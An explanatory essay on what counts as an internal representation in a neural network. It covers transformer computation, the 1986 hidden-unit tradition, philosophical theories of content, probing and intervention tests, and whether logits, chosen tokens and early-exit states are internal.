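# What counts as an internal representation in a neural network, and whether intermediate activations differ in status from outputs

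## How a language model computes, and what was first called an internal representation

People who study neural networks usually use "internal representation" to mean a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the city that a question is about. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic, and its numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Numbers go in, each layer transforms them, and numbers come out. Researchers mostly look for representations in the layers between input and output, but it is less clear why they should look only there. The output is also a pattern of numbers, computed by the same kind of arithmetic, and in a language model part of it becomes the next input.

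A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Almost all of these models use the transformer, a design from 2017, and the argument over what counts as internal to a model depends on a few details of that design.

### One token through the network

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while the tokeniser splits rare words into several. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each word in the example is one token and the full stop is another, the text has nine tokens. We will trace the ninth, which is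 the second "cat".

The network receives only an index number for each token. It uses this number to look up a row in a table called the embedding. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers, with 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2. Both occurrences of "cat" have the same row. GPT-2 then adds another vector that depends on the token's position in the text. Many later models include position information at the attention step instead.

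From here on the model keeps one running vector at each token position. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe these as parallel processing streams, and the usual name for them is the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. So a layer does not wipe out what earlier layers wrote, although a later addition can cancel an earlier one. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state. In symbols, with $h_t^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$:

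$$u_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_t^{\ell-1}\big), \qquad h_t^{\ell} = u_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{FF}_\ell\big(u_t^{\ell}\big)$$

Attn is attention, the only step that moves information from one position to another. FF is the feed-forward step, which works on each position by itself. (Both rescale their input first, which the formula omits.)

Each layer performs attention in several units called heads. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the ninth position, the head takes the dot product of the ninth query with each key from the first position through the ninth, and turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Another matrix converts the sum into a full-length vector, which is added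 to the residual stream. Because the sum excludes later positions, no hidden state depends on the text that comes after it.

Millière and Buckner use almost the same sentence about the cat to explain the induction head, a well-studied kind of head. It matches the second "cat" to the first, gives high weight to the token that came next, "sat", and so makes the model more likely to continue with "sat" again. The match is possible because an earlier head has added information, at the position of "sat", about the token before it. Even this simple task requires an intermediate result that appears in neither the text nor the answer.

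The feed-forward step multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer (6,400 numbers in GPT-2), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix that brings it back to 1,600. Without the nonlinear function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to a single one. GPT-2 has 48 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step.

The top layer outputs the final hidden state. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the residual stream at the first layer encodes little beyond the identity of the current token, and by the last layer one can read the prediction of the next token directly off it. The vector at the ninth position, which initially encoded "cat", now encodes a prediction of what follows that word.

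To get the prediction, the model normalises the final hidden state, which means that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row $w_i$ with the normalised vector is the score of token $i$, and the scores together are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

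$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

That completes one forward pass, a single run through all the layers that produces one set of logits for the next token. A short routine outside the network then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. Suppose it picks "sat". The routine appends "sat" to the text as the tenth token, the embedding turns its index into a vector (re-embedding, for short), and the layers run again.

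Newer models vary the details. The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keep the transformer design but modify the connections that make up the residual stream, compress attention so that very long texts take less computation, and include extra modules that predict more than one token ahead. Describing the residual stream as a single vector to which every layer adds is only roughly accurate for such models, but they still go from token to vector to scores to token.

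### Weights, activations and the cache

The entries of all these matrices are the weights, about 1.5 billion of them in the largest GPT-2. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model receives. The numbers the model computes for a given text are activations. They include the hidden states, the queries, keys and values, and, strictly speaking, the logits. The model applies the same weights to both occurrences of "cat", but their hidden states differ after the first layers because those of the second are computed from more preceding text.

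People blur this distinction when they say that a model "has a representation of" something. They may mean that the weights enable the model to produce a certain pattern whenever the topic comes up, or that the pattern is present now. The dispute over middle layers and outputs is about patterns present now, which are activations.

Attention keys and values are kept after the forward pass that produced them. To choose the eleventh token, the model uses the keys and values at the ten positions before it. No position depends on later ones, so the keys and values for the first nine are the same as on the previous pass. Instead of recomputing them, the software stores them at every layer in the key-value cache. Each new forward pass then processes one new position and reads the rest from the cache. Middle-layer results therefore carry over from one step to the next, along with the chosen token.

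The cache holds nothing that the model computed from the final hidden state or the logits, because attention in the last layer works on the vectors that enter that layer. The cache only saves time, since the model can recompute every entry from the tokens and the weights, up to rounding, if the software deletes it.

### Where the phrase comes from

Researchers began using the phrase "internal representation" for networks much smaller than today's language models. The classic source is *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a letter to *Nature* that made the standard training method famous. A year earlier, *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) had already described a network selecting its internal representations. That paper divides the network's units into visible units, which are its interface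 with the environment, and hidden units, whose states the environment never sets.

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, gives a longer account. Rumelhart and colleagues (1985) had circulated the text as a report the year before the book. The chapter opens with networks whose input units connect directly to their output units, and states that "in these cases there is no internal representation." Such a network can use only the coding supplied from outside, and it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. It therefore cannot perform some simple tasks, such as exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The inputs 00 and 11 have nothing in common but must give the same output.

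One hidden unit solves the problem. It has a threshold of 1.5 and receives both inputs at strength 1, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs at strength 1 and the hidden unit at strength −2. For the input 10, the hidden unit stays off and the output unit receives 1, which is enough to turn it on. For 11, the hidden unit turns on and the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. Rumelhart and colleagues call this a recoding of the input, and use "recoding" interchangeably with "internal representation". By this usage, a single unit that detects when both inputs are on is enough for an internal representation.

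Two conditions made a unit hidden. One was position. The *Nature* letter describes hidden units as "not part of the input or output". The other was supervision, and the mathematics shows it plainly. Training reduces the error

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\sum_{j}\,(y_{j,c}-d_{j,c})^2$$

where $c$ runs over the training examples, $y$ is the actual state of an output unit and $d$ is the state that the trainer wants it to have. The index $j$ runs over output units alone. A hidden unit has no $d$. The method works backwards from the output to find out how much each weight contributed to the error, changes the weights accordingly, and thereby settles what the hidden units respond to, without anyone having decided it beforehand.

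Rumelhart and colleagues did not count every unit between input and output as a hidden unit. Perceptrons, an earlier type of network, also had such units, called "feature analysers", but engineers had fixed their incoming connections by hand. Rumelhart and colleagues write in their letter that these are not true hidden units because the input completely determines their states, so they do not learn representations. This can't be quite the whole explanation, since after training the input also completely determines the states of learned hidden units. The difference is that the learned units got their connections from training rather than from an engineer.

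The letter's main example looks much like a tiny language model. It uses two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, which together give 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network receives a person and a relationship and must activate the output unit for the right person. The input and output layers each have a separate unit for every person, just as a language model has a separate index for every token. The 24 input units for people feed into six hidden units, which are followed by a central layer of 12 units and a penultimate layer of six. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the facts, and it got the remaining four right.

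They then looked at the weights leading into the first group of six. One unit responded mainly to whether the person was English or Italian, another to the person's generation, and another to the branch of the family. Nothing in the input or output coding marks a person's generation. The network learned to encode it because it helped with the task, and this could be seen only in the hidden layers. That is still the best short argument for examining a network's hidden layers. Yet they write in the same letter that a network can be said to "know" the facts if it produces the third term when given the first two, which tests only its outputs. They located representation in the hidden units but judged knowledge by behaviour, and nobody in 1986 seems to have felt a need to reconcile the two.

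In the main phase of training, a language model's error is $-\log p$ of the token that actually comes next in the training text. The text supplies a target for the output probabilities but not for any hidden state, so the old distinction between output and hidden units still holds. It is weaker in later phases, where developers often reward or penalise a whole answer without specifying the correct token at each step. The distinction by position is also less clear, because a language model has to feed its output back in to write anything longer than one token. The chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues did allow for output units that feed other output units, and noted that such units receive error both directly and through the units they affect, but only as an aside about a possible wiring.

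### A toy model and four test cases

A model small enough to check by hand makes it easier to keep these states apart. Its final hidden state has two numbers, h = (2, −1), and its vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. The toy model leaves out normalisation, so the logits are simply the dot products of these rows with h:

- A: 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2
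- B: 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −1
- C: 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1

The exponentials of 2, −1 and 1 are about 7.39, 0.37 and 2.72, which add up to 10.48. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.04 and 0.26, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. In this small example, anyone can recover h from the logits for A and B, but this may not be as easy in a real model.

Given the same h and the same logits, a routine that always takes the most probable token will return A, while one that samples from the probabilities will return C about a quarter of the time. Many systems also let the user set a "temperature", a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the logits become (4, −2, 2) and the probability of A rises to about 0.88. The token therefore depends partly on settings and chance outside the network, which change nothing in the layers below.

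Any definition of an internal representation should let us classify four states along this route. The first is a middle-layer activation, such as the hidden state at the second "cat" halfway up GPT-2. Many layers have yet to process it, and it can affect every later position through keys and values. The toy model has no such state because it starts at the final hidden state. That final hidden state, h = (2, −1), is the second, and only the unembedding uses it. The third is the logit vector, (2, −1, 1), which has one number per token and which the model computes from h with no further information about the text. The fourth is the chosen token, say A, a single index that the model takes as input on the next pass.

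By the 1986 standard, the middle-layer activation and the final hidden state are both hidden, the logit vector is output, and the chosen token is first output and then input. The boundary this draws is clear but oddly placed. Two dozen layers of attention and nonlinear computation separate a state halfway up GPT-2 from the final hidden state, yet both count as hidden. The logits count as output, although only a rescaling and one fixed matrix multiplication separate them from the final hidden state.

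Whether the boundary should stay there depends on three questions that the 1986 usage did not separate. The first is what makes a state a representation and not just a number that varies with the input. Millière and Buckner report that mainstream theories require more than recoding: the state must carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. The second is whether a representation is internal because of its place in the network, its lack of a training target, or its use by later steps. The third is whether the logits differ in kind from the states that precede them, or are one more activation, in which each number corresponds to a token.

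## What makes a state a representation

Rumelhart and colleagues treated recoding the input as enough to make a state a representation. But a recoded number may have no effect on what the network does, and calling it a representation would then add nothing to the observation that it varies with the input. Philosophers disagree about what else is required. Their disagreement matters more for a language model's output than for its middle layers, because some accounts readily count the logits as representations and others barely do.

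### Vehicle and content

The position of the needle on a petrol gauge stands for the amount of petrol in the tank. Philosophers call the position the vehicle and what it stands for the content. The content can be wrong, as when the needle sticks at half a tank and the tank is empty. In a neural network the vehicles are activations, and the content is whatever they are about, such as the grammatical number of a noun. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that the rest of the system interacts with the vehicle rather than its content. Later layers multiply and add activations, and they receive no other information about the noun.

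Harding takes the vehicle to be a whole pattern of activations, not a single vector:

$$h(D)=\{h(s)\mid s\in D\}$$

Here $D$ is the set of inputs that make up a task, and $h(s)$ is the network's activation for input $s$ at some fixed place. A single message is informative only relative to a code, so the toy model's hidden state (2, −1) is informative only once we know which vectors the model produces for other texts. One pattern can also carry several contents at once, such as whether each noun is singular or plural and the grammatical structure of the sentence. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a network may contain several vehicles in several formats, so there may be no single place where it represents things.

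Researchers often blur vehicle and content by using the word "feature" for both. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats a warning about this from Williams and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, first introduce features as variables in a model's computation, which researchers have to discover as physicists discovered subatomic particles. Later they write that representations are *of* features, which in that passage belong to the input data and so to the outside world. Yetman opts for the content sense, but then describes an experiment in which researchers clamped "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" of Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original activation. In that description, "feature" refers to the vehicle, because the researchers were changing something inside the model.

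The slip is harmless in that case, but it misleads when someone finds a pattern of numbers that correlates with a topic, calls it a feature, and concludes without further argument that the network represents the topic.

### What gives a state its content

On an informational theory, a state represents what it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the traditional examples: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. The usual measure is mutual information,

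$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where $Z$ is the property, $h$ the activation, $H(Z)$ the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z\mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows the activation. If half the sentences in a test have a singular subject, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit. If knowing the hidden state leaves 0.2 bits, the hidden state carries 0.8 bits of information about number.

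Defining representation by mutual information is precise but very permissive. Mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. The definition also leaves little room for misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. If the region responds in exactly the same way to an electric socket that looks like a face, then on a purely informational account it correctly represents "face or face-like thing". The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion of information, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that misrepresentation would be impossible if representing required carrying information in that sense.

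A simple causal theory says instead that a state represents what normally causes it. That rules out fire as a representation of smoke, but it has an awkward result for language models. The next token in a text comes after the logits and so cannot have caused them. On this theory the logits could not represent the next token, which is the one thing that training fits them to predict. (A causal theorist could appeal to earlier events that shaped both the text and the prediction, but then the theory is no longer simple.)

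Structural theories concern relations among many states. A map represents a city because the relations among its marks correspond to relations among the streets, and a traveller can use the correspondence. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that suggests a similar correspondence for colour. They gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers in 34% of cases, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairings at random. When they instead rotated the pairings, which changed every pair but preserved the relations among the colours, the figure was 36%. A model that had only memorised the pairs would be unlikely to produce that result. Yetman nevertheless warns against inferring a representation directly from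 behaviour, since a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map or may just have taken every right turn.

Teleosemantic theories tie content to function. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that function comes from the history of evolution or learning that explains why the system has the state. The response to the socket is then an error, because the face area has the function of detecting faces. Some versions, such as Karen Neander's, emphasise the process that produces the state, while others, such as Ruth Millikan's, emphasise the consumer, a later process that uses the state. Functions do not always settle the content. A well-known study found neurons in the frog's brain that respond to small dark moving spots and trigger the frog's attempt to catch prey. Decades later, researchers still disagree about whether these neurons represent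 food or small moving things.

A neural network's history is its training. Harding observes that this makes a network's functions easier to specify than an animal's, since engineers write down the objective. But a language model goes through several training phases with different objectives, and nobody has settled whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as part of its history.

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018) combines several of these ideas. It starts from relations that a system can exploit, which may be correlations or structural correspondences. As Harding summarises the part about correlation, a component represents a property if the correlation between them plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs a "task function", meaning a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The bend of the metal strip in a thermostat, for example,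 correlates with room temperature and might also correlate with ice-cream sales. Only the correlation with temperature plays an unmediated role in explaining how the thermostat keeps the room comfortable, since the bend correlates with sales only because both depend on warmth.

### Doing the job of a representation

William Ramsey argues for a more basic requirement, that a state is a representation only if it functions as one, and that passing on a cause is not enough. The angle of a car's steering column carries nearly perfect information about the steering wheel, and it makes the front wheels turn. A mechanic can explain all this by describing a rod that transmits rotation, and adding that the rod represents the steering wheel explains nothing further. By contrast, any explanation of how a road map helped a driver has to mention that its lines correspond to streets.

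Ramsey complains that researchers now call practically any causal intermediary between a network's input and its output a representation. Yetman quotes his remark that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which Ramsey considers empty. This deflationary view fits much of how machine-learning researchers talk, and Harding also reports that they often use "representation" as a synonym for "intermediate activation". If the word means only that, every middle-layer state is a representation and the logits are not, simply because of their position in the network, which answers the question about outputs but not in an interesting way.

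Baker and colleagues think the loose usage has meaning, and they sort existing concepts of representation into three levels. At the first, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. At the second, the state must also contain information relevant to the system's goals, in a format that a later process could use. At the third, the system actually uses the state, and the state has a causal effect on what comes later. Each level suits different research. Compressing images requires only the first, while finding out why a model made a mistake requires the third. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a neuroscience conference in 2024, no participant reported using a stricter concept in their publications than in their own thinking. Some thought about actual use but published about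 usability. The sample was small and consisted of people who happened to stop at a poster, but the results suggest how a claim about information can come to sound like one about use.

Yetman answers Ramsey with stricter conditions. A system's internal state represents a thing if the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. These conditions are jointly sufficient, but Yetman leaves open whether they are all necessary. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printer's factory as well as about the city, but it does not represent the ink because its owner does nothing that depends on the ink.

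The claim that language models have representations need not be trivial. It could have turned out false, because a model that merely looked up stored answers would not meet Yetman's conditions. But I doubt that these conditions fully meet Ramsey's demand, because the steering column seems to satisfy all four.

A car's steering column carries information about the steering wheel, the car's path depends on that information, the dependence holds over bumps and bends in the road, and the column is part of the mechanism. Perhaps a defender of Yetman's conditions would accept that the column represents the wheel in a very thin sense. Either way, researchers can test those conditions on a network, and nobody has a comparable test for Ramsey's demand.

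### Harding's three conditions and their tests

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. She presents these as conditions that different theories can share, not as a complete definition, and gives an experimental test for each.

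The test for information uses a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the property. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the usual procedure: researchers choose a family of functions that turn a vector into probabilities for the possible labels, fit the adjustable numbers on one set of examples and score the result on another. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot fall below the uncertainty that really remains given the activation. So if the error is $L$,

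$$I(Z;h)\ \ge\ H(Z)-L$$

If there is one bit of uncertainty about a property beforehand, and a probe predicts it from the activations with an error of 0.3 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.7 bits of information about it. A failed probe proves much less, since a better one might have succeeded.

Information is almost too easy to find in a network's states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses a mild assumption and the theorem that processing cannot add information about a property to show that a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can get. One could equally conclude that information in this sense cannot be used to distinguish one layer from another. Baker and colleagues point out that *usable* information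 can grow through processing even though total information cannot. For example, the signal leaving the eye already contains an object's identity, but only later brain areas put it into a form that a simple linear decoder can read.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which Harding discusses, guard against this. The researcher assigns a random label to each type of input and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels follow no rule, so a probe that scores well must have memorised them, and its success on the real labels is then poor evidence about the network. Control tasks do not catch every mistake. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a language model to tell true statements from false ones, and that accuracy collapsed when they tested the probes on negated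 versions of the same statements. The probes had apparently picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

To test whether a network uses the information in a state, researchers have to intervene on that state. In Harding's example, BERT, a Google model from 2018, completes the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If BERT relies on information about the number of "man", removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same vector may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, which an imprecise intervention might damage instead. As a control, Harding therefore also requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions after the intervention as before. A popular method that repeatedly deletes whatever a linear probe can read may not fully remove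 the property, since non-linear probes can still recover it, and may also disturb other properties.

An experiment on Othello-GPT, which Yetman describes, comes closer. Li and colleagues trained this small transformer only on lists of moves from games of Othello. Its moves were legal 99.99% of the time, and 99.98% of the time when they had withheld a quarter of the game tree from training. Nanda and colleagues then used a linear probe to decode from the residual stream whether each square held the current player's piece, the opponent's or none. When they added a vector that flipped one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Late in a game, however, the model's move was often determined before it had computed the board, probably because by then almost any empty square is legal. So a state may carry the same information throughout but affect the output only some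 of the time. If changing a state has no effect, that doesn't prove the state is unused, because networks often contain back-up routes to the same result.

Testing for misrepresentation requires a different intervention. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher shifts the activation so that probes identify the word as a noun, keeps their other readings nearly fixed, and checks whether the judgement improves. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word. Yetman drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong, because accuracy by itself explains neither success nor failure. Someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably go wrong, while a map that is right only about motorways serves a driver who stays on them. That is a fair point about explanation,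 but Harding requires only that error be possible, and without that requirement it is hard to say how a representation differs from a reliable effect. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes conditions for belief in particular, also finds the requirement redundant for its purposes.

### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem with powerful probes also arises with interventions, which had seemed to avoid it. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher matches parts of a hidden state with the algorithm's intermediate variables, replaces one part with the value it takes for a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Before the replacement, the researcher may use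 a reversible function, called the alignment map, to convert the hidden state to new coordinates, and then convert it back afterwards.

Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different hidden states at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have a state that leads to it. The steps of the algorithm must also fit into the network's order of computation. Roughly, the result holds because each input leaves a unique hidden state, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a hidden state from which the remaining layers produce that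 answer. Since the map itself runs the algorithm, the match can hold whether or not the network does.

Their experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With non-linear maps, even untrained models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complicated map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. Linear maps approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

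The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data, and in a separate experiment one proposed algorithm never scored much above 50%. Still, a perfect score for an untrained network is a serious warning. If researchers allow any map, they can find any algorithm.
Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false for some of it. Harding suggests using the simplest successful probes that could plausibly stand in for the layers that follow, but she says that identifying those probes is an open problem.

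### The four test cases

Harding designed the conditions for middle-layer activations. The hidden state at "man" halfway up a model can carry information about number, later layers can use that information to choose a verb, and the state can misrepresent the number. Whether a particular state meets the conditions for a particular property must be tested by experiment, with all the difficulties above. Finding a property with a probe is not enough to show that a middle-layer state represents it.

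The final hidden state is easier to assess. Only the normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax act on this vector, and a matrix followed by a softmax has exactly the form of a linear probe. We therefore know how the rest of the network decodes the vector, at least for the next token. If the model predicts well, the vector contains information about that token. The network uses this information, and the vector can also favour the wrong token.

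Showing that the final hidden state represents the number of the subject is much harder. A probe may well find number in it, but to pass Harding's test for use, an intervention would have to change the information about number, leave other readings alone (the control condition) and still affect the output. Any change to the final hidden state that affects the output also changes the reading of the next token. Strictly speaking, a similar problem arises in the middle of the network, because the remaining layers amount to a very complicated decoder for the next token. But Harding allows relaxing the control condition, and this makes sense in the middle layers. An intervention there may change number while simple probes for the next token give much the same answer, and later layers then compute the effect on the verb. No layers follow the final hidden state, so this reason for relaxing the condition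 doesn't apply to it.

The logit vector is the hardest case. Harding's set-up treats the probabilities for the next token as the system's output, but her definitions also allow us to treat the logits as one more activation, with the softmax and the sampling routine as the downstream system. The toy model's logits were (2, −1, 1), which gave token A a probability of 0.71 and token C about 0.26. If A is the next token, making all three logits equal lowers its probability to 0.33, which makes the output worse, so the logits pass the test for use. If C is the next token, raising its logit from 1 to 3 increases its probability to about 0.72 and reduces the error, $-\ln p$, from 1.35 to 0.33, so by Harding's standard the original logits misrepresented the next token.

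The logits therefore pass the test, but almost trivially, because the intervention changes the same scores from which success is calculated. Ordinarily, only the sampler uses these scores. It uses them to choose an index, and would do the same if the vocabulary were a list of chess moves. Critics could reasonably compare the logits to the steering column. On a teleosemantic account, though, the case that they have content is unusually strong, because the main phase of training adjusts the whole network so that these scores predict the next token.

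Whether the logits also have content about the world is a separate question, and such content could conflict with their content about the next token. Suppose a text lists common mistakes in geography, and one line reads "The capital of Australia is". The next token is probably "Sydney", so a model that gives "Sydney" the highest score has predicted the text correctly, even though the capital is Canberra. Shifting the scores towards "Canberra" would make the prediction worse, so for the task of predicting text, the original logits did not misrepresent anything. If developers later reward the model for true answers, the same scores may count as an error. Yetman objects to making representation relative to a task, because a map of Toronto should help to explain many different journeys. However, it is hard to see what other than the task could determine whether the logits misrepresent something.

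Shea's condition leads to the same conclusion. The logits for "waves" and "wave" correlate with whether the subject is singular or plural, but this helps the model predict text only because the subject's number correlates with the verb that follows. Since the correlation with the next token explains the model's success, the logits represent that token and not the subject's number. But if a clinic's software uses the logits for "yes" and "no" to estimate the chance that a patient is ill, the logits have a consumer that treats them as information about the patient. Baker and colleagues allow for users outside the system, and note that such a user may change what a state represents, as when an authentication system uses a recording of someone's brain activity merely as a signature.

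During training, the next token already exists, so the logits can be wrong about it. When the model generates new text, there is no next token until the sampler uses the logits to choose one. Philosophers distinguish states meant to fit the world, like beliefs, from states meant to make the world fit them, like intentions. Yetman limits his account to the first kind. During generation, the logits look more like the second kind, at least for the next token, and it would be odd to call them a mistaken forecast of a choice that they determine, apart from the random draw.

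The chosen token cannot misrepresent the next token, since it is the next token, but it is a better candidate than the logits for representing properties of the world. Suppose the sampler picks "wave" after "The man with the children". On the next pass the whole network processes that token, and later layers may continue the text as if the subject were plural. Replacing "wave" with "waves" changes little except number. If the continuation improves, the token has passed Harding's tests for use and misrepresentation, and the network that processes it is a real consumer. Most replacements are less clean, because swapping one token for another usually changes several properties at once. The token is also drawn at random, so the preceding text does not determine it, whereas the input determines $h(s)$ in Harding's set-up. This weakens the information the token carries but does not remove it.

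## What makes a state internal

A chosen token can carry content that the rest of the model uses, but few people would call a word on a screen an internal state. They could have several reasons, because "internal" has at least four senses. A state can be internal by position, if it lies between the system's input and output; by access, if users do not see it; by use, if further processing in the same system reads it; or by supervision, if training sets no target for it. The hidden units of 1986 met all four conditions, so nobody needed to say which one mattered.

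Access is the easiest criterion to set aside, because it depends on how a model is offered to users rather than on the network itself. Anyone who downloads an open model can print every hidden state without changing the computation, and a company can withhold the logits from its customers without changing the logits.

Use in this sense is weaker than Harding's use condition. It requires only that something reads the state, while Harding's condition is about whether the system relies on information about a particular property. Baker and colleagues call a similar idea availability. If a state in one brain area cannot influence a second area, processes in the second area cannot use it, however well the information is formatted.

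Supervision needs a little more care, because training corrects every state in the network, not just the output. With error $E=-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next, the derivatives for the logits and for the normalised final hidden state are

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i}=p_i-[i=y],\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial h}=\sum_i\big(p_i-[i=y]\big)\,w_i$$

where $[i=y]$ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. If C comes next in the toy model, the derivatives for the logits are about 0.71, 0.04 and −0.74. Training therefore lowers the scores of A and B and raises that of C. For the hidden state they are about −0.04 and −0.71, so training mainly raises its second number. But it does so only because of the current unembedding rows. With different rows the same text would call for a different change, so this correction does not amount to a target.

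The table applies the four senses to the test cases, the key-value cache and a hidden chain of thought. A hidden chain of thought is text that a model writes to work through a problem and that the provider does not show to users. The access column assumes an ordinary user of a chat application.

| State | Position | Access | Use | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer activation | internal | internal | internal | internal |
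| Key-value cache | internal | internal | internal | internal |
| Final hidden state | internal | internal | internal, but only the unembedding reads it | internal |
| Logit vector | depends on the sampler | usually internal | depends on the sampler | not internal |
| Chosen token | not internal | not internal | internal | not internal |
| Hidden chain of thought | not internal | internal | internal | depends on the training |

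The last cell varies because developers may train a model on written-out solutions, which give every token a target, or reward only the final answer. The senses conflict most over the logits. Users rarely see them, but training targets them directly, and the answers in the other two columns depend on whether one counts the routine that picks the token as part of the system.

### Moving the end of the system

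Suppose an engineer attaches one more layer after the toy model's logits, and this layer merely copies its input. The vector (2, −1, 1) now lies between the input and the output, so by position it has become internal, although neither the numbers nor the model's behaviour has changed. That is a poor reason to reclassify anything. (Strictly speaking, a further step already follows the logits, since the softmax turns them into probabilities.)

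The case for counting logits as internal is stronger if an added layer combines them. For example, the layer might add together the scores of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" and compare the sum with the corresponding sum for "no". The logits would still have their old meaning, however, because the earlier training tied each one to a token.

Retraining the whole network with the extra layer could break the tie between each old logit and its token. The training target would then apply to the new layer's output, and nothing would keep the first old logit as the score for token A. Suppose the unembedding rows for A and B trade places and the new layer swaps the two scores back. The old logits become (−1, 2, 1) while the output stays (2, −1, 1), and the training error is the same for both arrangements. Adding a copying layer changes the old logits' position immediately, and their use changes if the new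 layer does useful work on them. Only retraining changes their supervision and could turn them into an ordinary hidden vector whose numbers somebody would have to decode.

The same problem arises in the middle of the network when a model stops early. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) describes early exit as ending the computation at an intermediate layer once the model's confidence is high enough, which saves time and computing power. If a 40-layer model stops after layer 20, the software applies an unembedding to the hidden state there and emits the highest-scoring token. That hidden state is now the final one, but its values are the same as if the other 20 layers had run. If position determines whether a state is internal, this state's status depends on what happens after the model computes it.

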